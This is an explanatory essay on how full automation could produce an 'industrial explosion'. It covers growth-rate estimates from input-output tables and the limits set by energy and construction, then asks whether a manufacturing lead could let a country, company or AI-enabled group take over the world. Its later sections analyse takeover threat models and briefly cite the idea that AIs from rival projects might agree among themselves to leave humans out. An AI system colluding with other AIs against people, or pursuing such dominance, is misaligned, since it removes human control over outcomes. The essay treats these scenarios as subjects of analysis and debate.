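Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, calculated growth rates from data on existing industry in a 2026 series, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, and summarised the work for a wider audience in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). The calculation uses input-output tables, which the economist Wassily Leontief developed in the 1930s. Each column lists what one industry buys to make its products. The column for aluminium smelting, for example, lists how much electricity, ore and machining smelters buy for each dollar of aluminium they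 sell. The US government surveys businesses every five years to fill in the table, and the latest detailed version covers about 400 industries in 2017. Other tables list the equipment and buildings that each industry owns and how fast they wear out.

One can use these figures to calculate the von Neumann growth rate. This is the fastest rate at which an economy's physical capital can reproduce itself if all output is reinvested. For example, an imaginary economy has only two products, steel and machines. Each machine in a steel mill makes 10 tonnes of steel a year. Each machine in a machine shop makes two new machines a year and uses 7.5 tonnes of steel for each one. A tenth of all machines wear out every year.

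A stock of 100 machines grows fastest with 40 in the shop and 60 in the mill. The 40 make 80 new machines a year, which takes 600 tonnes of steel, exactly what the other 60 produce. Ten machines wear out each year, so the stock grows at a rate of 70 percent a year. If new machines start work as soon as they are ready, the stock doubles in just under 12 months.

Growth is slower if the machines are divided differently. With 20 machines in the shop and 80 in the mill, the shop makes only 40 machines a year, 500 tonnes of steel go to waste, and the stock of machines grows at 30 percent. No real economy has the fastest-growing mix of industries either.

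For many industries the same balance becomes

x = Ax + Dx + gBx

x is the list of what each industry produces in a year. Ax is what the industries use up as inputs, Dx replaces their worn-out equipment, and gBx is the new equipment they need to grow at the rate g. In the two-product economy, each machine produced per year ties up half a machine in the shop and three-quarters of a machine in the mill, or 1.25 in total. The equation for machines is therefore 1 = (0.1 + g) × 1.25, which gives g = 0.7. With 400 industries, a computer has to solve the equations, but there is still only one growth rate at which all the industries can grow together.

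### About one doubling a year

Binder added two more industries to the American table, one making robots and one selling computing. He priced a robot body at $30,000. If it worked around the clock in place of people who cost $30 an hour, it would do about $260,000 of work a year and pay for itself in six weeks. The main results are:

| What the calculation includes | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
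|---|---|---|
| Free labour, plants running as they do now | 0.61 | 14 months |
| Robots and computing at estimated cost | 0.56 | 15 months |
| The same, with plants running as in a national emergency | 0.79 | 11 months |
| Also costlier mining and energy, and construction delays | 0.59 | 14 months |
| Also a share of output for consumption | 0.32 | 26 months |

The first two rows show that the robots make little difference to the growth rate, because most of the capital in a fast-growing economy would be in machinery, metals, construction and energy. Tables for other rich countries give similar rates, so the result isn't peculiar to American industry.

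These rates are far above any in the historical record, and Binder attributes the gap to how people use their output. Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces things that have worn out. Building a second set of factories would be pointless when nobody could staff them. If robots could staff them, owners might reinvest far more. An economy that reinvested half of its output would double every 20 months, and so would the flow of goods to people.

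The cost of computing is less certain than the table suggests. Binder assumed that $425,000 of data-centre equipment could do the thinking of about 130 workers, based on a rough estimate of how much computation a brain does. Plausible estimates run up to a hundred times higher. At the top of that range, the same equipment would replace only one or two workers and take almost five years to earn back its cost, at $70,000 a year per worker. Binder tested only a tenfold increase in robot and computing costs, which lengthened the doubling time to a little over two years at normal running hours. AI has been getting cheaper quickly, so a high starting cost would probably delay growth rather than prevent it.

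A bigger weakness is that an input-output table uses averages. Its single row for semiconductors covers both the simple chips in a washing machine and the advanced ones that only a few plants in the world can make. A shortage of one lithography machine, or of the magnets that delayed Tesla's robots, would not appear in the table. When readers raised this problem about chips, Binder answered that these were a small part of the capital required and that an industry with long delays could expand earlier. That works if investors see the shortage coming, but it is less convincing for the first few years, when the makers of the scarce part may have no reason to expect demand to multiply.

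### How much faster it could get

The one-year figure assumes that robots copy the methods of 2017, which suited human workers and wages. Binder later considered what would happen if robots used existing or past methods that suited them better. Their factories would not need offices, payroll systems or excavators with cabs. It would also make sense to use cheaper machines that wear out sooner, because building a machine to last 30 years wastes steel when the economy doubles every year.

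Older, more labour-intensive methods would also speed growth. American industry has spent decades replacing workers with machines, which raises output per worker but uses more equipment per tonne of product. If labour were free, the growth rate calculated for the 1947 economy would be more than twice that for the 2017 economy. A steel mill that needs fifty workers and little machinery is a bad investment today, but would be a good one if the workers were cheap robots. With all these changes, Binder's central estimate is a growth rate between 1 and 2 per year, or a doubling every four to eight months.

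He also allowed for AI running the average plant better. The best tenth of American plants get at least 50 percent more out of the same inputs than the average plant, and he assumed AI could close about a third of that gap. The resulting gain is far smaller than the threefold gain Davidson and Hadshar expect from better-run firms, and it seems the safer guess.

Davidson and Hadshar put more weight on learning. In many industries, costs halve after output has doubled somewhere between one and five times. If robots became half as expensive, the same factories could make them twice as fast, so the doubling time would halve too. With three doublings to each halving, the robots would take a year for each of the first three doublings, six months for each of the next three, then three months, and so on:

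3 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ...) = 6 years

This is the same kind of series as J. Storrs Hall's "Zeno's Factory", but in years instead of hours. The total would be ten years if it took five doublings to halve the cost, and two years if it took one.

No physical process can follow such a series to its end. Davidson and Hadshar calculate that sunlight could power about 100 trillion humanoid robots, a billion times as many as had been made by 2025. Reaching that number would take 30 doublings, after which the doubling time would be a few days, a few hours or less than a second, depending on the learning rate. A doubling time of less than a second is plainly impossible, which is a reason to be cautious about extrapolating a learning curve over 30 doublings.

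They therefore turn to biology for an upper limit. Fruit flies can double in about a day in ideal conditions, and rats in about six weeks, so things with brains and moving parts can copy themselves in days or weeks. But flies and rats, like bacteria, live on food they don't have to produce, whereas robots without outside suppliers would have to double the mines, smelters and power stations along with themselves. The comparison is therefore poor evidence about how fast an economy could grow, though it is good evidence about how fast a complicated object can assemble itself.

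### Waiting for concrete and electricity

Construction delays limit these gains. If a factory takes L years to build, the materials in it come from an economy that was smaller than the one it will serve. For an economy with a single product, the growth rate is then

g = r × e^(−gL)

where r is what the rate would be without the delay. With a delay of six months, a rate of 0.7 falls to about 0.54, and the economy doubles every 15 or 16 months instead of every 12. That is a modest loss. But a rate of 7, which would double the economy in five weeks, falls to 2.3, and the doubling takes nearly four months. Machines ten times as productive would make growth only about four times as fast. To get down to weeks, the builders would have to shorten the delays as well as improve the machines.

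Energy is the other constraint. Binder calculated each industry's payback time, which is how long its equipment must run to make enough of its product to rebuild that equipment, including what its suppliers use. An economy can't grow faster than one divided by its longest payback time, and in practice it grows more slowly because industries also have to supply one another.

| Industry | Payback with today's fuels | Payback with solar power |
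|---|---|---|
| Electricity generation | 30 days | 19 months |
| Oil and gas extraction | 41 days | 4 days |
| Machine tools | 29 days | 29 days |
| Iron and steel | 18 days | 19 days |
| Computing | 10 days | 10 days |
| Doubling time of the whole economy | 7 months | 17 months |

A solar farm takes a long time to pay for another like it because nearly all its cost comes at the start. Fossil fuels would allow faster growth, but cheap oil would run out by the time the economy had grown about fourfold, and burning enough coal to keep growing would greatly damage the climate. Metals are less of a problem. Mining is only about 1 percent of output, so it could become much more expensive without slowing growth much. Copper ore would get steadily poorer, but aluminium can replace copper in most wiring.

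Binder estimated how fast energy supplies could double with better technology by sketching a solar power system designed to last one year instead of 25, with very thin panels and as little metal as possible. It would generate as much energy as was used to make it in about ten days, even with storage and 1,000 kilometres of power lines. Counting the factories and the delays, such a system could double in ten days to a month. It relies on a type of solar cell that nobody yet makes on a large scale, and Binder leaves open whether production of robots and chips, with their long supply chains, could grow as fast. The estimate is far from a plan for reaching Davidson and Hadshar's upper limit, but it gives that limit some support by showing that energy would not rule out doublings in weeks.

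### If machines can't do everything

Economists have studied full automation with simpler equations and reached a similar answer. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a review of the theory that they revised in 2025, start from an economy where machines and people can do the same jobs:

output = A × machines + B × workers

A is roughly the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. Owners can use each year's output to add machines, but they can't add workers in the same way. The first term therefore eventually becomes much larger than the second, and growth depends on A and on how much people save. If A also rises, growth speeds up. Trammell and Korinek find that automating production is enough to raise growth dramatically under almost any standard assumptions.

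Automating only research has a less certain effect. Under one common estimate of how quickly new ideas become harder to find, it would raise long-run growth by only 50%, because people would still have to make the goods. If machines did both, growth could keep accelerating, as long as the extra research paid for by rising output outpaced the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek have extended that condition to a model in which better chips and better software both increase the number of artificial researchers.

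Land and other natural resources slow this growth but don't stop it. They account for less than 5 percent of income today. If their share stayed at 5 percent, doubling all the equipment would raise output by 93 percent instead of 100, and after ten doublings each machine would produce about 30 percent less than at the start. In the long run, the growth rate would settle at the rate of technical progress divided by the resource share. With progress of 1 percent a year, output would grow 20 percent a year and double every three and a half years. To keep output doubling every year, a growth rate of about 0.7, technology would have to improve by 3.5 percent a year, which is fast by past standards. Annual doubling is therefore more plausible for the first few doublings than indefinitely, unless AI also speeds up research.

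The best-known low estimate comes from Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel-winning economist, who calculated that AI would add about 1 percent to American GDP over ten years. Binder objects that the calculation in effect holds AI at its 2023 abilities for the whole decade, an objection that has become stronger as AI has improved. The two results hardly conflict, because Acemoglu estimated the effect of AI doing a small share of tasks somewhat more cheaply, while Binder estimated the effect of machines doing all of them.

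Most of the disagreement is about the range between those cases. Jones and Tonetti, two economists at Stanford, treat production as a chain in which the tasks that improve slowly hold back the rest. They estimate that 87 percent of productivity growth from 1950 to 2023 would not have happened if American businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, even with their existing machines improving as they did. Better machines help less and less when people still have to do everything else. By the same logic, a robot economy's growth would depend on the last few jobs that robots couldn't do.

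Binder replies that if people still had to do one task in twenty, workers released from the other nineteen could move to it, and production could grow twentyfold before labour ran short. By then somebody would probably have automated the last task. The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that the released workers can do the remaining task. If that task is repairing the optics in a chip plant, even a million former drivers would be little help for several years. How far production could grow also depends heavily on the share of work left to people. If people still did a quarter of the work, production could grow only fourfold, which is two doublings.

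Rapid physical growth might also appear slower in national accounts. In Epoch AI's interview *Economics of AI*, Philip Trammell points out that real GDP "is not a quantity". Statisticians build it from prices, and the price of anything that machines make in bulk would collapse. Trammell and Korinek describe a special case in which machines can make more machines without human help, but people remain essential for producing consumer goods and services. If capital earned a third of the income in those consumer industries and the stock of machines doubled every year, consumption would double only every three years. Binder measures physical output instead of GDP for this reason.

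### Possible and likely

Someone who reposted *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026), an interview with Binder, commented that his work shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives little indication of how likely it is. That is fair, and Binder largely agrees. He writes that economists who predict slow growth are implicitly predicting that full automation will not happen, and that they may be right. An input-output table can't show whether full automation will happen, because it only describes what existing factories need.

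Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reviewed the arguments about explosive growth in 2023, defining it as growth about ten times as fast as is normal in rich countries. They found it plausible if AI could replace human labour broadly, but did not think high confidence was justified. They thought many objections were weak because nobody had quantified them. It is easier to say that resources will limit growth, for example, than to say at what rate. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) called their review, and an earlier report by Davidson, useful thought experiments with limited methods. In Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, a debate with Besiroglu, the economist Matt Clancy doubted that anyone could trust a growth model so far outside the conditions it was built for. Besiroglu replied that growth had sped up greatly before.

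Clancy's doubt applies less to input-output tables than to most growth models, because making a tonne of steel takes about the same amount of ore at any growth rate. It does apply to what the tables leave out, such as prices, ownership, law and politics, which would all change if output doubled every year.

Regulation is the most obvious obstacle. Governments could forbid robot factories, refuse planning permission or keep human workers in certain jobs. Binder thinks this would delay growth but not prevent it, because the factories could go almost anywhere and a country that allowed them would soon be much richer than its neighbours. Erdil and Besiroglu likewise thought that a lasting halt would need long-term cooperation across the world. Both arguments are about whether the growth would ever happen, and they easily allow for a delay of five or ten years. A delay could make the eventual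 change steeper. If engineers kept improving robots while the law barred them from factories, the robots would already be cheap and capable when the law changed.

Demand might also limit growth, since people can use only so many cars, but not early on. Binder estimates that giving everyone in the world the living standards of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, which is over three doublings.

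### The first few years

Even if full automation became possible tomorrow, the economy could not start doubling every year at once. It makes too many restaurant meals and too few machine tools, like the two-product economy with its machines in the wrong place. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* models the change with a simple formula. The old economy goes on producing Y a year and invests a fraction i of that in a new, fully automated sector, which reinvests everything it makes and grows at the von Neumann rate r. After t years the new sector's capital is

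K(t) = (iY / r) × (e^(rt) − 1)

If it takes v dollars of capital to produce a dollar of output a year, the new sector matches the old one, and total output has doubled, after

T = (1 / r) × ln(1 + rv / i)

Suppose that v is 3, roughly its value in the United States. With r at 0.7 and 5 percent of output going into the new sector, T is about 5.4 years. Other values give:

| Share invested | Doubling every 2 years (r = 0.35) | Every year (r = 0.7) | Every 6 months (r = 1.4) |
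|---|---|---|---|
| 13% | 6.3 years | 4.1 years | 2.5 years |
| 5% | 8.8 years | 5.4 years | 3.2 years |
| 1% | 13.3 years | 7.6 years | 4.3 years |
| 0.1% | 19.9 years | 10.9 years | 6.0 years |

Binder takes 13 percent as the upper limit because about that share of American output now goes into buildings and equipment. His own examples, about five years for 13 percent and twelve for 0.1 percent, are close to the middle column. Cutting the investment 130-fold makes the wait less than three times as long, because the new sector soon supplies most of the investment for its own growth.

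The formula overestimates how fast small investments would grow, though, because it assumes that the new sector can make everything it needs, in the right proportions, from the first day. One-thousandth of American output is around $30 billion a year, and a single advanced chip plant can cost $20 billion. A sector that small would have to buy its chips from ordinary suppliers, so its growth would depend on theirs, as it does for any machine with low closure.

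Binder also ran a more realistic model with 71 industries, in which nobody's consumption falls. Machinery and metals double within months because a fast-growing economy needs far more of them than exist now. Electricity and other utilities grow slowest, since they are already large and need a lot of equipment. If half of output goes into investment and construction takes six months, utilities double in 4.3 years and double again in another 2.3. Scrapping shops and offices for their materials saves a few months at most. There would be about 20 million robots after four years and hundreds of millions after eight.

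Binder expects investors to bid up the price of machinery and building work at first, and factories might hire more people during the boom. Growth would then reach the threshold before goods in general became cheaper, whereas people usually expect cheap goods to come first.

The simple formula also shows what the change would look like from year to year. With 5 percent invested and r at 0.7:

| Year | Total output compared with the start | Growth during the year |
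|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.02 | 2% |
| 2 | 1.07 | 5% |
| 3 | 1.17 | 9% |
| 4 | 1.37 | 17% |
| 5 | 1.76 | 29% |
| 6 | 2.56 | 45% |
| 7 | 4.17 | 63% |

Growth rises very fast but doesn't jump in any single year, and in the first year it is no higher than in an ordinary good year. Somebody who watched only total output might notice nothing unusual until the third year, although orders for machine tools and robots would have shown the change much earlier. It would still be a shock to institutions, because annual growth would rise from a normal rate to nearly 30 percent in about the time it takes to plan and build a large power station.

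Self-replicating manufacturing could also start without a dramatic invention. Trammell and Korinek note that if machines can do all human work, however expensive they are, rising wages will eventually make them worth buying. The process starts when a robot goes from costing slightly more than a worker to costing slightly less, even though hardly any prices change at that point.

Growth would be abrupt only if the doubling time were much shorter. With a doubling time of two weeks, which people imagine for nanofactories, the same formula gives less than five months for total output to double. This result assumes that nanofactories appear in an economy like today's. If robot factories came first and grew for ten years at the rate in the table, the first nanofactory would enter an economy about 27 times as large, and its competitors would have about 27 times as much machinery.

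## Whether a lead in manufacturing could bring a sudden takeover

Fast growth alone does not put anyone in charge. If every country's factories doubled every two weeks, the world would become very rich, but the balance of power might hardly change. To take over, one group would have to get so far ahead that the others could not catch up or resist, and then use its extra output to gain control. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson argued about both steps in November 2008.

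### Yudkowsky and Hanson in 2008

In *Total Nano Domination*, Yudkowsky started with the computer industry, where no firm or country had compounded an early lead until it dominated everyone else. He thought this was because nobody in computing makes most of what they use. His example was Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse, who hoped to use better software tools to build still better ones. Even if that had gone very well, Engelbart would still have bought chips from Intel and power from the electricity company. He could not have improved their work, and they would have sold the same things to his rivals.

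How much a group gains from becoming more efficient depends heavily on how much of the work it does itself. If a firm does half the work that goes into its product and becomes ten times as efficient, the product still costs 55 percent of what it did before. If the firm does all the work, the cost falls to 10 percent, and nobody else gets the benefit.

A group with a mature nanofactory might be able to produce nearly everything it needs. Yudkowsky pointed out that atoms are in effect perfectly machined spare parts, and that a factory able to build solar cells could collect its own energy. He did not address the need to separate and purify the atoms in rock, air and water first. Such a group could keep its improvements secret and use them to make more, without trading with anyone.

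Yudkowsky then imagined 100 groups racing to build self-copying machines, with one succeeding a week before the rest. He did not think replicators alone would let the winner govern the world, even though he cited Freitas's work on runaway replicators for the claim that some types could spread across the Earth in two days. The winner would also need weapons or means of surveillance, and each would take a great deal of design and engineering. A week would be far too short unless somebody had already published finished designs. The other groups would also have machines that could copy most of themselves, and their governments would still have nuclear missiles.

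He was willing to believe in a gradual path for nanotechnology, mainly because of the debugging problem. He noted that programmers already control every bit in a computer, yet it still takes millions of them to make computers do what people want. The gradual path still made him uneasy. For example, he could not predict what would happen to nuclear deterrence if American intelligence reported that Russia would have self-copying machines within a year.

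Yudkowsky's view changed when he added fast minds to the scenario. Nanofactories are already common, and several countries are racing to run scanned human brains as software. On molecular computers these "uploads" might think 10,000 times as fast as people, so a team with a one-hour lead would get more than a year of research out of it. The uploads could spend that year making themselves faster. Hanson asked whether the scenario relied on the team building more hardware than everyone else put together. Yudkowsky replied that a cubic metre of molecular computers and a megawatt of electricity might be enough. The danger here comes mostly from the speed of thought. Manufacturing matters because nanofactories can turn a better chip design into working hardware in minutes, whereas a new chip plant takes years.

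Yudkowsky did not expect uploads to come first, and thought AI would be more dangerous than uploads. He argued that AI projects had too little in common to trade improvements easily, and that people could not install those improvements in their own brains. Even if many AI projects stayed equally advanced, their AIs might reach an agreement that left humans out.

Hanson doubted that any group would become so independent, for the reasons he had given in "Dreams of Autarky". But he accepted that the first self-copying plant could bring a large and sudden advantage if production was still expensive when it arrived. He reasoned similarly about brain emulation, his term for uploading. If the scanning and modelling were ready while computers were still expensive, emulations would replace workers gradually as computers got cheaper. But if the last piece of the modelling arrived when computers already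 cost far less than wages, the group that had it could become enormously rich. So could whoever supplied the last missing part of an otherwise cheap self-copying robot.

### How much a lead multiplies

If a group has a lead of L and its stock of machines doubles in time T, then by the time its rivals start, the stock has grown by a factor of

2^(L/T)

provided that nothing else has limited it. A week's lead therefore multiplies the stock by about 11 if it doubles every two days, but adds only about 1.3 percent if it doubles every year.

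| Doubling time | One-week lead | Three-month lead | One-year lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 11 times | 50 trillion times | physically impossible |
| 2 weeks | 1.4 times | 90 times | 67 million times |
| 1 month | 1.2 times | 8 times | 4,096 times |
| 1 year | 1.01 times | 1.2 times | 2 times |

Once the rivals grow at the same rate, the ratio between them stays constant, but the absolute gap keeps widening. *The staggering welfare consequences of catch-up growth*, a post about countries that adopt AI late, compares this to the Tour de France, where a fixed gap in seconds becomes a growing gap in metres as the riders speed up downhill. A group that is one doubling ahead has one more factory than its rival when it owns two, and a million more when it owns two million.

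The factor applies to whatever the leader started with, which is easy to forget. Eleven times one nanofactory is 11 nanofactories. Suppose a producer with 1 percent of world industry doubles every year while everybody else stands still. It needs to grow 99-fold to match the rest, which takes about 6.6 years. If the others start doubling too after one year, the producer ends up with about 2 percent of world industry and stays there. In general a group that starts with a share s needs a lead of

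T × log₂((1 − s) / s)

to match all the others combined. For a country with a quarter of world industry that is about 1.6 doubling times. The same lead in months is therefore worth far more to a large country than to a laboratory.

### Smooth ground, steep ground and cliffs

Two days after Yudkowsky's essay, Hanson published *Total Tech Wars*. Any new technology benefits some people more than others, so anybody can describe its arrival as a race or a war. Hanson argued that a total war exists as soon as a sizeable group believes in it. A government that expects its rival to use nanofactories for conquest will stop sharing research, and the rival will notice and do the same. Big transitions also make the outcome of a contest less certain, which encourages whoever is behind and frightens whoever is ahead. Hanson thought governments habitually exaggerate the advantage of being first, and mentioned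 a "vast graveyard" of wasteful projects they had started for this reason.

Yudkowsky answered that the technology itself determines whether one group could take over. He described three possible landscapes. On smooth ground, nobody pulls far ahead even if everybody keeps their work secret. On steep ground, a secretive leader can outgrow all the others, but no one can if the competitors share their advances. Where there are cliffs, one further discovery may let its owner take over even if competitors share their advances. He thought nanotechnology was probably on steep ground and AI among the cliffs. In his view, the expectation of a winner-take-all race could bring one about only on steep ground.

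The lead-time formula gives a rough idea of when sharing research, which shortens the lead, could prevent a sudden takeover. If the doubling time is a month and sharing cuts the lead from a year to a month, the leader's multiple falls from 4,096 to 2. With a doubling time of a year, the same cut lowers it only from 2 to 1.06, and even the full year's lead would be too small for the leader to dominate anyone. At a doubling time of one hour, even a day's lead would multiply the stock nearly 17 million times if the inputs were available, and no realistic amount of sharing would close the gap. By this measure, the robot economies of the previous section, which double about once a year, would give a leader only a modest advantage. Nanofactories that double in days would turn even a short lead into a very large advantage, and may be near the point where sharing could not close the gap.

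Hanson did not rule out cliffs, but he said he had not yet heard a good argument for them. He also warned that a project might start a serious conflict by announcing that its AI would take over the world, even if the AI could not. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), researchers at the RAND Corporation, make a similar point about today's governments. They think an all-out race, driven by the belief that the first state to build human-level AI will keep an overwhelming advantage, is itself a serious risk to the United States. They propose instead that the country make its AI industry harder to disrupt and prepare defences against whatever a rival might build, so that it can survive coming second.

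### From more output to control

A lead in production becomes a takeover only if the leader can turn it into something that other countries cannot resist. Yudkowsky guessed that even the Soviet Union could not have conquered the world with a modern computer sent back to 1950, because the Soviets could not have built the chip plants needed to make more computers. He thought a nanofactory sent back with a library of finished designs, including power plants and surveillance devices, might have been enough.

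Much depends on that library, which is unlikely to exist alongside a big lead. The easiest way to get thousands of tested designs is for many firms to spend years making things in nanofactories, but then the leader's rivals have nanofactories too. A group that builds the first self-copying factory in secret has the lead but has to design almost everything itself.

Energy and land would also limit a leader's growth. Phoenix's tabletop factory could copy itself in about 12 hours, so a week's lead would turn one factory into 16,384. Together they would weigh about 150 tonnes, make about 500 tonnes of goods a day and need 3.3 gigawatts, as much as three large power stations produce. That output would be remarkable for a new company but small compared with the more than five million tonnes of steel the world makes each day. After a second week there would be 268 million factories, which would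 need about 54 terawatts, nearly three times as much power as humanity now uses from all sources. Supplying that with solar panels that averaged 50 watts per square metre would take about a million square kilometres, roughly the area of Egypt. Growth would therefore slow sharply at some point in the second week, just as the leader was becoming important.

Self-copying factories, unlike a computer program, would also be very hard to hide. Satellites can detect the heat from an ordinary power station, and a group that took over part of a desert would attract attention much sooner. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* recalls how American and British weather aircraft discovered the first Soviet nuclear test by catching radioactive dust on paper filters. Even then, some senior American officials refused to believe that their monopoly had ended. The article expects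 no equivalent of those filters for a breakthrough in AI. Governments might therefore miss the invention that makes self-copying factories possible but still notice the factories. How much time that would leave them depends on how quickly the factories double.

Rivals that noticed would still have their existing weapons. A country that can destroy its enemy's cities after being attacked is very hard to conquer, even if its factories are out of date. North Korea's economy is tiny compared with the United States', but its nuclear weapons make an invasion very unattractive. Several writers think that a large enough lead could overcome this deterrent. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that a big lead in AI could let one power disarm another without suffering devastating retaliation. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), a survey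 of such views, quotes the investor Leopold Aschenbrenner's claim that a lead of "mere months" could be decisive. It also reports the argument that robot factories could produce thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile.

A country with a large manufacturing lead might try to build enough interceptors to stop a rival's missiles. Suppose the rival has 500 missiles and each interceptor has an 80 percent chance of hitting its target. With one interceptor per missile, about 100 missiles get through. With four, the average falls to 500 × 0.2^4, or 0.8, and with six it is almost zero. This calculation assumes that the interceptors miss for unrelated reasons, but a decoy that fools one of them will probably fool all six. The rival could also build more missiles or send bombs by other routes. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI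 Race*, report the political scientist James Fearon's view that even a superintelligent AI would struggle to overcome such countermeasures. They add that fear of a first strike could make states quick to shoot in a crisis, whether or not the fear is justified. A country that saw its rival building ten thousand interceptors would have a reason to act before they were finished.

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) suggests that military strength depends mainly on having many of the most important weapons, such as drones, and that slightly better AI would not make up for having far fewer. This is a reason to doubt that a small lead in AI is decisive, but it makes a lead in manufacturing look more important.

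The closest historical case is the United States after 1945. It made about half of the world's manufactured goods and was the only country with nuclear weapons for four years, but it did not take over the world. American leaders never seriously tried to, so the case doesn't prove that they would have failed. They also had few bombs, about nine in mid-1946 and about 50 two years later, and the Soviet Union had a huge army in Europe. If the United States had been able to double its stock of bombs every week, a takeover might have been more feasible.

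The last obstacle is the spread of know-how. Britain once banned the export of textile machinery and forbade skilled workers to emigrate, but in 1789 Samuel Slater memorised the designs and left for America, where he helped to build a cotton mill. A post introducing RAND's work on the subject gives British machinery and American semiconductors as examples of leads that looked commanding but wore away. Self-copying machines would be even more attractive to steal than advanced chips, because a thief could turn one unlocked nanofactory into an industry after enough doublings. AI might make secrets easier to keep, though. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of an essay about economic dominance argued that leaks and spying would fall steeply once AIs did the research, because hardly any humans would know the important details. That seems right for research that stays inside a data centre, but it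 helps much less with a product sold abroad, because a buyer can take it apart.

### Outgrowing everybody else

A country might not need to fight to take over the world. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "decisive strategic advantage" in 2014 for a lead in technology and other resources large enough to allow "complete world domination". In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson considers whether a country could gain such a lead just by growing its economy, without attacking anybody or breaking any international rules.

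If two economies grow at the same steady rate, the larger one stays the same number of times as large. Davidson's argument needs growth that speeds up as an economy gets bigger, as in the models of accelerating growth that Roodman and others fitted to history. If the growth rate is proportional to size, an economy that starts at Y₀ follows the curve

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where k is a constant. Suppose one economy starts at 60 and the other at 40, and they don't trade or copy each other. If the larger one grows by 10 percent a year at first, the smaller one grows by 6.7 percent, and the gap opens like this:

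| Year | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Larger economy's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 5 | 120 | 60 | 67% |
| 8 | 300 | 86 | 78% |
| 9 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 9.9 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

The two economies diverge mostly in the final year, and by the last row the larger one is doubling every two or three weeks. If growth levelled off at one doubling a year, as in Binder's main estimates, the smaller economy would keep a substantial share. The argument therefore depends on both acceleration and very short doubling times. Davidson and Hadshar think doublings could eventually take days or weeks, but they place this in the nanotechnology stage.

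Trade weakens the argument further. If countries trade freely, the size of the trading bloc matters more than the size of any one country. The United States has about a quarter of world output, so the rest of the world could form a bloc three times as large and outgrow it. Davidson thinks a leader would need more than half of world output before it could stop trading with the rest of the world and stay ahead. He considers that possible, since Britain's share of the world economy grew eightfold during the industrial revolution, and the United States and its allies together already have more than half. Cutting off trade would also reduce the leader's output, because no country can make every kind of machine it needs. Davidson imagines output initially falling to a third of its previous level. That would be a catastrophe in an ordinary economy, but one that doubled every year would recover in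 about 19 months.

Davidson finds the spread of technology the most convincing objection. American AI systems would earn the most by working with the factories, mines and workers of other countries. For instance, an AI might direct the staff of a German plant in building robots, which could then build more robots in Germany. To stop this, the American government would have to forbid American companies from making very profitable sales. Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest, but only with a large and well-coordinated effort to keep its technology from spreading. He thinks such an effort would most likely come from a group of allied countries extending today's export controls, and otherwise perhaps from a small group that had seized power in a coup. Members of such an alliance would have to consider that it could itself split. If 51 equal partners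 left 49 other countries behind, 26 of the partners could then outgrow the other 25.

In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, the RAND economist Tobias Sytsma (2026) also found that whether a lead lasts depends on the circumstances. Sytsma simulated two competing economies thousands of times, varying how good their AI was, how widely they used it and how much hardware they had. In some runs the follower caught up because technology spread or the leader could not build fast enough. In others even a modest lead grew into extreme dominance. This could happen without an intelligence explosion, a rapid cycle of AI systems improving AI, if wide use of AI generated data and profits that went into better AI and more hardware. The follower could often delay or avoid defeat in those cases, but its efforts worked much better while the gap was small. The model assumes that AI can replace human workers completely,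 so it gives little evidence of how likely these outcomes are.

The country that leads in AI might not lead in manufacturing. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, worry that authoritarian states could grow faster because they can reinvest more of their output and ignore environmental rules. For example, if two countries start with the same amount of industry, and one's doubles every 12 months while the other's doubles every 20, the first will have four times as much after five years.

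In Forethought's podcast on the physical effects of AI, Davidson and William MacAskill suggest that having twice a rival's GDP could amount to a 30-year technological lead, enough for military dominance. Economies have recently taken about that long to double. As a general rule, this is much too strong. The American economy is more than ten times the size of Russia's at market exchange rates, so the rule would put the United States about a century ahead, yet Russia can still deter it. The rule makes more sense if the extra output comes from new inventions that also improve weapons. Moorhouse's interview with Binder also treats physical output as a source of hard power.

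Davidson also asks whether a single company could do it. He supposes that a company with a monopoly on the best AI acquires $1 trillion of equipment, while the rest of the world has about $400 trillion of productive capital. To overtake everybody else in nine months, the company would have to double its equipment every month, reaching $512 trillion. Davidson would bet against that happening soon after AI reaches human level, because he expects a doubling time of about a year. He later wrote that still more capable AI would make it more plausible. At one doubling a year, the company would need more than eight and a half years, and a government seems very unlikely to leave it alone for that long. In 2008 Carl Shulman, who joined the discussion between Hanson and Yudkowsky, thought that any American or Chinese president who understood the situation would probably nationalise such a firm.

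Space could make a temporary lead permanent. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so whoever controlled the rest would have almost all of it. In a November 2026 episode of Forethought's podcast, Davidson and Avi Parrack consider whether SpaceX's new rocket could give the United States about 99 percent of the world's launch capacity and let it shut rivals out of space. That might make up for a Chinese lead in industry on Earth. They also discuss how rivals might respond, by jamming, hacking or attacking launch sites. A country could get away with claiming the solar system only if it were already very strong, so controlling space looks more like a way to keep dominance than to achieve it.

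### AI as the designer

In 2008, the limited supply of designs was the main reason to expect a delay between building self-copying machines and being able to do much with them. AI has since weakened that reason. Rendall and colleagues note that AI coding agents now play a crucial role in AI engineering. In a November 2026 essay for Forethought, James Tillman argued that AI companies had begun in the previous year to build models that keep improving their answer to a problem, using far more computing than they ever used on one task in training. The owner of such a model could spend a large sum on computing for a single important design. Tillman expects the method to work best where a model can easily detect partial progress, such as in mathematics and computer security.

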